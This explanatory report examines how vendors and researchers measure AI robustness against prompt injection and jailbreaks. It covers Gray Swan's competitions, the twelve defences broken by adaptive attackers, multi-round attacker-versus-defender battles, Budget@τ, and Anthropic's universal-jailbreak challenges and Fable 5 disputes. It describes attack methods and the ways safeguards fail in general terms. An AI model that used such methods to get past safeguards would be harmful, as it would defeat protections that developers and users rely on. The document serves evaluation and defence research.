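This rule lowered some models' scores more than others'. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also satisfied the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the second judge in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the action. Its headline rate was 0.5%, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by headline rate, but about eight times as vulnerable by harmful actions alone.

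Gray Swan turned the competition into a reusable test by keeping up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and running them again on every model. In this test, 2.5% of the attacks worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rates are higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

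An attack's success depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark full of attacks that beat weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable, and adding a few dozen that beat strong models can show that it is not.

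Dziemian and colleagues published the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. They kept the rest private but offer to run the full benchmark on request. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, so that it could improve its defences. This is a sensible use of the data, but if Gray Swan shares later attacks in the same way, a developer may have trained on some of the attacks used in its next test.

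### When two success rates can be compared

By September, five different tests had produced a failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Attacks | What the rate counts | Sol's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors, OpenAI, July | Known attacks | Attacks that worked | 0.0% |
| Search and function calling, OpenAI, July | Stronger versions of known attacks | Attacks that worked | 9.0% |
| GPT-Red, OpenAI, August | Automated attacker that adapts | Average success per try | 3.77% |
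| Gray Swan, Anthropic, July | 1,130 attacks from people | At least one success in 15 tries | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, OpenAI, September | 1,810 attacks from people | At least one success in 15 tries | 27.0% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a way to decide which of these numbers belong side by side. They treat a measured attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and how often, what resources and information they have, and how the testers combine repeated tries into one result. A comparison is sound if it meets two conditions:

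- **Conceptual coherence:** the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing in the first place.
- **Measurement validity:** each measured rate is a valid measurement of its own underlying probability.

The first condition would fail, for example, if a new drug were called better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in a well-known jailbreaking study, which reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival's. The study counted its own method as successful if the best of 392 responses to a request worked, but judged the rival on a single response. With 392 responses, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

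They also showed how often repeating a request succeeds without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. (Some of the requests were not really harmful, which is a separate validity problem.) Their paper uses jailbreaks as its running example, but the reasoning also applies to prompt injection.

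### GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% and 27.0%

The two Gray Swan scores for Sol pass part of the test. Both estimate how often at least one of 15 tries works, so the counting method doesn't explain the difference between them. The difference could come from the attacks, the version of Sol or the protections around it.

The attacks certainly differ. TechFeed puts Anthropic's set at 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, while OpenAI used 1,810 from competitions held in the first quarter of 2026 and in April. A larger set doesn't necessarily make a harsher test. Suppose a scenario has 40 attacks, two of which work on a given model, and the tester draws 15 at random. The chance of drawing at least one that works is 62%. If the tester adds 40 attacks that don't work on this model, the chance falls to 34%, though the model is as vulnerable as before. Adding attacks that do work would raise it. "The Gray Swan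 benchmark" therefore refers to several tests, and a score means little without the edition.

The version of Sol may also differ. Anthropic published its card on 24 July, before the updated Sol existed. By September there were two versions, and OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may reflect later versions. A developer would ordinarily test a competitor's model through the service the competitor sells, with any protections it includes, but can give Gray Swan any version of its own model.

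OpenAI describes the tested Astra as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model) but does not say what the safeguards were or whether Sol had the same ones. If Sol did not, some of the improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% is due to the safeguards.

Even identical methods could produce a gap of this size, because each score is an average over only 28 scenarios. At 20%, the standard error could be as large as 7.6 percentage points if most scenarios either always break or never do. So the difference between 20.0% and 27.0% doesn't show that either company made a mistake.

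The scores of the companies' own models can't be compared directly, because the two cards used different attacks. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 tries in Anthropic's card, and Astra scored 8.5% in OpenAI's. Since Sol appears in both cards, a buyer might use its scores to scale Astra's down by 20/27, to about 6.3%. That would be valid only if the change of attacks affected Astra and Sol in the same proportion, and the results from the first competition suggest that models respond very differently to the same attacks. Opus 5 may well be more robust than Astra, but showing that would require running both on the same edition, with the safeguards stated.

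### Astra's 99.79% and 8.5%

Attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time in OpenAI's test and 8.5% of the time in Gray Swan's. The two scores look further apart because OpenAI's 99.79% is the rate of successful defence, while Gray Swan's 8.5% is the rate of successful attack.

Most of the remaining gap could come from the counting. OpenAI reports an attempt-level rate, averaged over every query that GPT-Red sends to the defender, whereas Gray Swan's figure counts a success if any of 15 tries works. If each try succeeded independently with probability 0.21%, at least one in 15 would work with probability

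1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 3.1%

That is still well short of 8.5%. To reach 8.5% in 15 independent tries, Gray Swan's attacks would have to succeed at least 0.59% of the time on average, and more often if the successes cluster in a few scenarios. So Gray Swan's attacks were at least 2.8 times as effective per try against Astra as GPT-Red's.

The same calculation overestimates Sol's failure rate. At 3.77% per try, it gives about 44% within 15 tries, but Gray Swan measured 27.0%. Clustering could explain why Sol's measured rate is lower than predicted, but not why Astra's is higher. From Sol to Astra, the failure rate fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's.

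A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, as it had trained Sol, and the model improved most against the attacker used in its training. Gray Swan's attacks came from many people with different habits. The threefold improvement is still substantial, and it gives customers the safer guide to how Astra will do against attackers it wasn't trained against.

### Errors by the grader

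Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition can fail even when two tests use the same attacks and count in the same way, because graders make mistakes. Let α be the true attack success rate. The grader recognises some share of the real successes, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts some share of the failures as successes, the false positive rate (FPR). On average, the measured rate is

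measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of responses correctly for both. Yet the measured success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. This happens if the grader has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Using the same grader and knowing its overall accuracy are therefore not enough to compare the two systems.

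False positives matter most at the low failure rates in the newest cards. If no attack worked on Astra, a grader that wrongly flagged one response in 500 would still produce a failure rate of 0.2%, almost exactly what OpenAI measured. The error grows when a scenario counts as failed if any of 15 tries is flagged. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and independent errors, an invulnerable model would appear to fail in about 7% of scenarios. Gray Swan's programmatic check of the agent's actions should keep such errors rare where it applies. In the first competition, it covered 39 of the 41 scenarios, and the other two relied on a language model's judgement alone.

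OpenAI has found grading errors in its own tests. When Wallace and colleagues ran human-written attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a human reviewer found that the attack had failed. They also warn that noisy labels sometimes make a score of 100% impossible. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to translation requests that did not break its rules.

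Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the grader's error rates separately for each system under test. OpenAI does not give these rates in its prompt-injection results for Astra, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the last 0.21% is real and how much is grader error. Having people check a few hundred recorded successes and failures would narrow the uncertainty.

### Google, Meta and open-weight developers

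Early in 2026, VentureBeat found that only one AI developer, Anthropic, published detailed prompt-injection rates. OpenAI has since started publishing them too. Gray Swan's first competition provides outside figures for Google's models, although Google is not among the partners that Dziemian and colleagues name. At least one attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in every scenario. When Gray Swan reran its selected attacks, 45% worked on that model and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Both models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what Google sells now.

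Meta helped run the competition, and its SecAlign-70B was one of the four open-weight models tested, along with Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. Open-weight models were generally easier to attack than Claude or GPT models. Most models ran with thinking switched off so that those without a thinking mode would not be at a disadvantage. That choice may have affected the ranking, since in the rerun 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without.

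The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a good example of a smaller vendor being candid about its testing. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tested the Beam model by replaying 85 recorded agent sessions with an injection added. The report warns that Shade had trained against Claude models and that comparisons between models need caution. An attacker trained against Claude may do worse against other models, so a low success rate for Beam would not show that it is more robust than Claude.

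Claims about open-weight models should be the easiest to check. An outsider can download the exact version that the developer tested, keep it unchanged for years, and attack it as often as they like without having their account closed. The developer can't answer a bad result by pointing to a newer snapshot. But the download contains only the model, so checking a claim about a hosted assistant built on it requires testing the assistant itself, with the operator's permission.

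## Twelve published defences tested again by stronger attackers

Researchers who invent a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection usually publish how it works, so outsiders can attack it about as freely as they can an open-weight model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

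| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording tells the model which instructions to trust or what to refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching 95% or more, RPO 98% |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
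| Secret knowledge | The system runs a hidden check that attackers are not supposed to know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Some of the original claims were quite precise. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks worked on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with ready-made planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the same benchmark, and 96% worked. The 2% may well have been accurate, but it applied only to a fixed list of attacks.

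### Programs and people as attackers

All the attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and kept the most promising attempts. The gradient-based attacker used the model's weights to calculate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for language models and used it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that learned from its scores and received the methods section of each defence's paper. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

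People broke every scenario in the competition, including the 29 that the search attack also tried. The search broke 69% of those 29. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and one success was enough, while the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A large group of people was therefore a harder test than the search, but one hired red-teamer might not be.

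The rates in the table come mostly from models that the attacks beat easily. When the defences ran on GPT-5 Mini, the search attack's success rate ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the system fixes its plan of action before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks. The results therefore don't show that every defence fails.

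Several of the twelve defences also made attacks harder. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the search attack typically needed 13 queries for its first success. With PIGuard it needed 46, and in 29% of scenarios it never succeeded. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking from 11.1% to 0.4%. A claim that one of these defences makes attacks harder by a stated amount might have survived the study.

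### Why static tests overstate robustness

With no defence, GPT-5 Mini fell to AgentDojo's standard attack 0% of the time and to the search attack 75% of the time. The standard attack also succeeded 0% of the time when Nasr and colleagues added any of seven defences. A vendor could have added any of the seven to GPT-5 Mini and truthfully reported that no attack worked, although the defence had contributed nothing to that result.

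The attacks in a static test are older than the defence, so the developers may have trained it on them. A real attacker starts from the finished defence and looks for attacks it doesn't stop.

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on disrupting the signal that standard attacks follow, which a modified attack could get around. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised developers on how to test such defences. They argued that a defence needs a threat model, because without one the claim is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Developers should then try as hard as they can to break their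 own defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that defence, since resisting attacks that ignore it is "necessary but not sufficient". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences. Nearly all had passed adaptive tests by their own developers, but many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for theirs.

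*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests the same defences on two models, first against a fixed set of 300 harmful requests and then against an adaptive attacker with ten tries at each. On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the best defence let through 9.7% of requests in the fixed test and 45.0% in the adaptive one. Across both models and all the defences, the rise was between 8 and 40 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed test also ranked two defences in the wrong order, so a buyer who relied on it could have chosen the weaker one.

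The best defence also refused more harmless requests. On prompts that only looked dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a robustness claim should include a figure for wrongful refusals or lost usefulness, measured on the same version of the system.

### How success grows with the number of tries

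Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested how much having more rounds helps an attacker against stronger models. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model drafts replies to support tickets and must not include a certain referral code. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered earlier ones, while the defender started each round with no memory of them. They ran 945 of these battles and counted how many the attacker had won by each round.

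| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 broken | GPT-5.4 broken | Gemini 2.5 Pro broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A vendor that tested only one round could have reported a rate of 0% for two of these models. The rates were still rising when the researchers stopped at round 15 to save computing costs. The small difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, and it depends on how success is defined. Under a broader definition that counts protected text anywhere in the output, Opus does worse, at 15.2% compared with 10.8% for GPT-5.4.

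More tries can help an attacker because it gets lucky or because it learns, and the experiments disagree about which matters more. When Bayoumi and colleagues hid the model's replies from the attacker, it still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests against their best defence, not far below the 45.0% on the full set with replies visible. By contrast, in three of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, attackers that remembered earlier rounds won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without memory won none with the same 15 tries.

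The attackers without memory in the second experiment could not see even their own earlier attempts, so they may have kept repeating themselves. The targets were also much stronger models, which may be hard to break by luck alone. Either way, a budget of "15 tries" is incomplete unless the claim also specifies what the attacker remembers and sees between tries.

### Budget@τ, with a worked example

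Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose measuring how many tries an attack needs to reach a chosen success rate, τ (tau), rather than the usual measure of how often it succeeds within N tries. They call this number of tries Budget@τ. Budget@90%, for example, is the number of tries per request at which 90% of forbidden requests have worked at least once.

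The measure is useful because rankings can change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other method.

Suppose two models, A and B, each give in to 2% of forbidden requests on a single try. Model A is equally vulnerable to every request, so each try at each request has a 2% chance. After N tries, the share of requests that have worked at least once is

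1 − 0.98^N

Model B averages 2% too, but some requests are easy for the attacker and others are very hard. Feng and colleagues describe such variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, which has two parameters, α and β. If α = 1 and β = 49, the average is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, and their formula for the share broken after N tries simplifies to

N / (N + 49)

| | Model A | Model B |
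|---|---|---|
| Broken after 1 try | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Broken after 10 tries | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| Broken after 100 tries | 86.7% | 67.1% |
| Budget@10% | 6 tries | 6 tries |
| Budget@50% | 35 tries | 49 tries |
| Budget@90% | 114 tries | 441 tries |

On Model B, the attacker breaks the easy requests early and is left with the hard ones. Breaking 90% of requests therefore takes nearly four times as many tries as on Model A, although the two models would score the same on a test with one try per request.

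The choice of τ matters as much as the number of tries. At τ = 10%, both models in the example have a budget of six. Budget@90% is of little use to a customer who would suffer badly from one leaked mailbox, because the damage is done long before that threshold. A vendor could advertise the budget of 441 and leave out the budget of six.

Measuring these budgets by brute force takes many queries, but estimating them can take fewer. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also predicted Budget@95% from 200 tries for three combinations of attack, model and grader. The predictions were within about 20% of the true budgets, which were 484, 320 and 223 tries. These tests used one benchmark and two fairly weak models.

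The method also assumes that tries are independent, so it can underestimate an attacker who learns. And if some requests are unbreakable, the curve levels off and a high τ may never be reached. In the battles that Jain and colleagues ran, Budget@5% was two or three rounds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between six and ten for the other two models. Budget@50% can only be reported as more than 15 rounds for all three.

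### What a vendor can promise despite the objections

Adaptive tests can be expensive, as vendors may reasonably object. A competition with hundreds of people is beyond many small companies, and the $20,000 in prizes would be only part of the cost. Cheaper tests are within reach. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacker and its targets on a single consumer graphics card, with a laptop doing the grading. The 945 battles between frontier models took about 26,000 model calls, which any vendor of such models can afford. A vendor that cannot afford a test can say so. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards? (2026)*, a study of combined jailbreak defences, tests all but one of its defences against an attacker who knows the defence, and identifies the one it lacked the budget to test this way.

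Repeating an adaptive test is harder than repeating a static one. The attacker writes new attacks each time, the search attack in the twelve-defence study varied a lot between runs, and hosted models change. Even saved attacks are unreliable. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences against the model they had originally beaten, 67% worked again. (Against the other models, only 12% did.)

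An outsider can still check a bounded claim, like the 2% figure for the browser assistant, without reproducing the same attacks. The vendor has to keep the tested version available and agree beforehand on how many runs to make and how to combine the results. Saved transcripts help settle arguments about whether a particular attack succeeded.

The most serious of these objections is that the results depend on the attacker's skill. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 changed a lot when its testers built a better attacker, and the battles between models show a similar effect. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.4 against the same three models.

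A claim can reduce this dependence by requiring the tester to pass a qualifying test, in which the attacker must first reach a stated success rate on a reference model without the defence. This is a better standard than years of experience or a professional certificate, because neither measures success against this kind of system. The search attack broke 100% of scenarios on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its failures against PIGuard on that model are some evidence of PIGuard's effect. It broke only 75% on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so some of its failures on the defended version were probably due to weaknesses in the attack. Using several attackers also helps. Three models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they needed three times as many battles.

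The vendor can also set how much access the attacker has. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on one model without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. In the tests of filters, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a commercial service might hide. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that attackers know the design, and allow a defence to depend on a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A vendor whose result depends on attackers not knowing the design should say so, because a leak or a published paper would end the protection.

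A vendor should state the limit on an attacker's effort in tries for programs and in hours for people, because a program can make hundreds of tries while a person is composing one. More tries within one run may add little. The search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that several independent runs would have achieved more. A vendor that claims robustness against "800 tries" should therefore specify whether that means one run of 800 or eight runs of 100.

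A bounded claim does not have to cover every future attack. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model may reveal something important about a defence without refuting what its developers claimed. If a vendor claims robustness against someone who spends up to 40 hours planting text in web pages, an attack that takes 400 hours does not refute the claim. A new technique that works within the 40 hours does refute it, even if nobody had thought of it when the vendor wrote the claim. An expiry date limits this risk for the vendor.

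Some defences have held up under adaptive attack, so a vendor that accepts such terms need not expect to fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents (2026)* reports that attacks on a defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards, though the result is preliminary and the sample size was three. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models (2026)* describes an attacker that evolved over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. However, a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked none of the planted secrets in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is much easier than recognising harmful advice, so a claim based on this result should cover only the protection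 of known secrets.

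## The claim that no universal jailbreak was found

Vendors sometimes report that skilled people attacked a system for a certain number of hours and none of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests. *State of Jailbreaks* likens it to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information. Its author, Davies, works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models. Most jailbreaks unlock only one answer or task, but a serious attack usually takes many requests.

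To refute a claim that no universal jailbreak was found, an outsider has to know what the vendor would have counted as one. Anthropic defined this much more precisely for a public challenge in 2025 than for the launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

### Anthropic's 2025 challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on machine-written examples based on a list of allowed and forbidden content. It then ran two searches for a universal jailbreak.

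The first was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype of the filters. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and let the public attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025.

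The public challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the first participant to pass all eight with different jailbreaks would earn $10,000, and the first to pass them with a single universal jailbreak would earn $20,000. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages over about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline because the participant had fed in parts of the last answer and had to rework the method for some other questions. All four participants received prizes, $55,000 in total.

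On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found" after about 3,700 hours, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's final results, published four days later, included one universal jailbreak and the same number of hours. Leike's statement may well have been true when he made it.

The 2025 claim was well suited to testing because Anthropic fixed the questions, dates and standard of success beforehand and left the filters unchanged all week. Some judgement was still needed, as the borderline case shows, and the automated grader made mistakes. It returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1% of submissions, and for 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of results. It also regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short.

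The two searches do not show that the prototype was stronger than its successor. If a crowd finds one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour search will find none about 44% of the time.

### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

In 2025 the filters had to stop a model from answering questions, and by June 2026 Anthropic also had to stop models from carrying out cyberattacks. Fable 5, released on 9 June, is Claude Mythos 5 with extra classifiers, including the cybersecurity screen that falls back to Opus 4.8.

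In the models' system card, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously", and a task-specific jailbreak as one that works for a particular task. The definition sets no number for "most", so two people could easily disagree about whether a method that works on half the tasks is universal.

The best-known figure comes from a public bug bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated as "on the order of 1,000 hours". Participants found no universal jailbreak but did find two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Only a smaller, private competition used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. At the public bounty's pace of 100 attempts an hour, 2,000 would be 20 hours of work, although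 a submission may have taken longer than an attempt.

The card also discloses that participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and that they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

An outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without a jailbreak. But UK AISI needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single-message cyberattack requests. The two results can both be right because UK AISI's test was adaptive, unlike the partner's static one.

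### What outsiders achieved, and how Anthropic answered

After about two more days, UK AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a strategy that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite Fable's safeguards. The company took five days to adapt the strategy from an earlier version of the safeguards. Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, failed to complete any of the tasks they tried.

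Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently discussing cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest was public information. Distinguishing the model from the classifiers is fair, because Anthropic's claim was mainly about the classifiers. But outsiders could not verify which model had produced which output, and Anthropic's test for a true jailbreak, "meaningful assistance", leaves the vendor a lot of discretion.

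Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Anthropic said in a July post on its safeguards that such leaks were out of scope, and noted that it publishes these prompts itself.

Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic still maintained that "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak", now citing "thousands of hours" of work by governments, outside companies and its own staff.

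Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the controls ended, reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor and trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time.

### Which results would refute the claim

Taken at its word, the claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak survives all of these reports.

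| Reported result | Does it refute "no universal jailbreak"? |
|---|---|
| Two task-specific jailbreaks in the public bounty | No, each needed changes specific to its task |
| UK AISI gets answers to single cyber questions | No, if the claim concerns whole tasks; possibly, if it concerns questions |
| UK AISI gets through several steps of some tasks | No, but reliable completion of most tasks would |
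| Trajectory Labs exploits a Firefox flaw | No, its jailbreaks did not carry over to other tasks |
| Pliny's screenshots | No, unless one method got past the classifiers across most cyber tasks |
| Amazon's vulnerabilities and exploit code | No, the method unlocked a narrow kind of work |

The institute's first result is the hardest to classify. Under the 2025 rules, a method counted as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed answers to every question on a list. A method that gets answers to single questions might have won that challenge, depending on how many of the questions it worked for. In 2026 Anthropic was more concerned with long tasks. That is reasonable for a model that can act, but a reader who remembers the earlier standard could think the new claim is stronger than it is.

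Tests that count successes request by request raise a similar problem. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, uses four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests against Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8. It counts an attack as successful if at least four of five judge models agree. Even hundreds of successes would not refute Anthropic's claim unless one method accounted for enough of them. They might still matter a great deal to a customer worried about one particular request.

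Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is closer to a falsifiable claim because it specifies the attackers and roughly how long they have, but "hold up" is ambiguous. UK AISI refuted the prediction within hours if the phrase means that nobody gets any forbidden answer, but its roughly two days of work did not refute it if the phrase means that nobody finds a universal jailbreak.

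Anthropic's July post helps by listing what the classifiers should block, from ransomware to discovering vulnerabilities that other models cannot find. It also proposes a 0-to-4 severity scale for jailbreaks, with breadth as one of four criteria. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth. A technique that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets an overall severity of zero, whatever its other scores.

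That second rule makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes severity depend on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, when nothing else could find it, and would score zero today. A claim of "no severe jailbreaks" could therefore become true without any improvement in the safeguards, because other models had gained the same capabilities.

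### Hours of expert work

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives the institute's most recent general findings on how long safeguards withstand attack. Its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding them was taking longer for some models and kinds of request. For biological misuse, the time an expert needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports a rise from "minutes to several hours".

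This is real progress, though the 40-fold figure compares one pair of models on one kind of misuse. The improvement also started from a very low base. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The security company Penligent reports that OpenAI disclosed in its July card for GPT-5.6 that the institute had also found universal cyber jailbreaks.

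Six hours by UK AISI and 1,000 hours by bounty participants are therefore not directly comparable. The institute's testers are professionals who bring methods from earlier systems. The 3,000 hours in Anthropic's first bounty average 16 per person, and the 3,700 in its public challenge average 11, so these totals may include few people who worked on the problem for a full week. The hours can also omit preparation, such as the time Trajectory Labs spent on its strategy before the five days of adapting it.

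Better tools can also make an old figure obsolete. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, according to *Updates on AISI's work*. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply the technique to Fable's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. That is better evidence than another five days of older methods would have provided. UK AISI warns against using its time on Fable 5 to rank the model's safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

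### Stating the requirement before the search

In February 2025, UK AISI published advice that would have prevented some of the arguments over Fable 5. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. A developer should state what its safeguards must achieve before it gathers evidence about them. UK AISI recommends that third parties either collect the evidence or assess what the developer has collected. The developer should also plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch. It then decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient.

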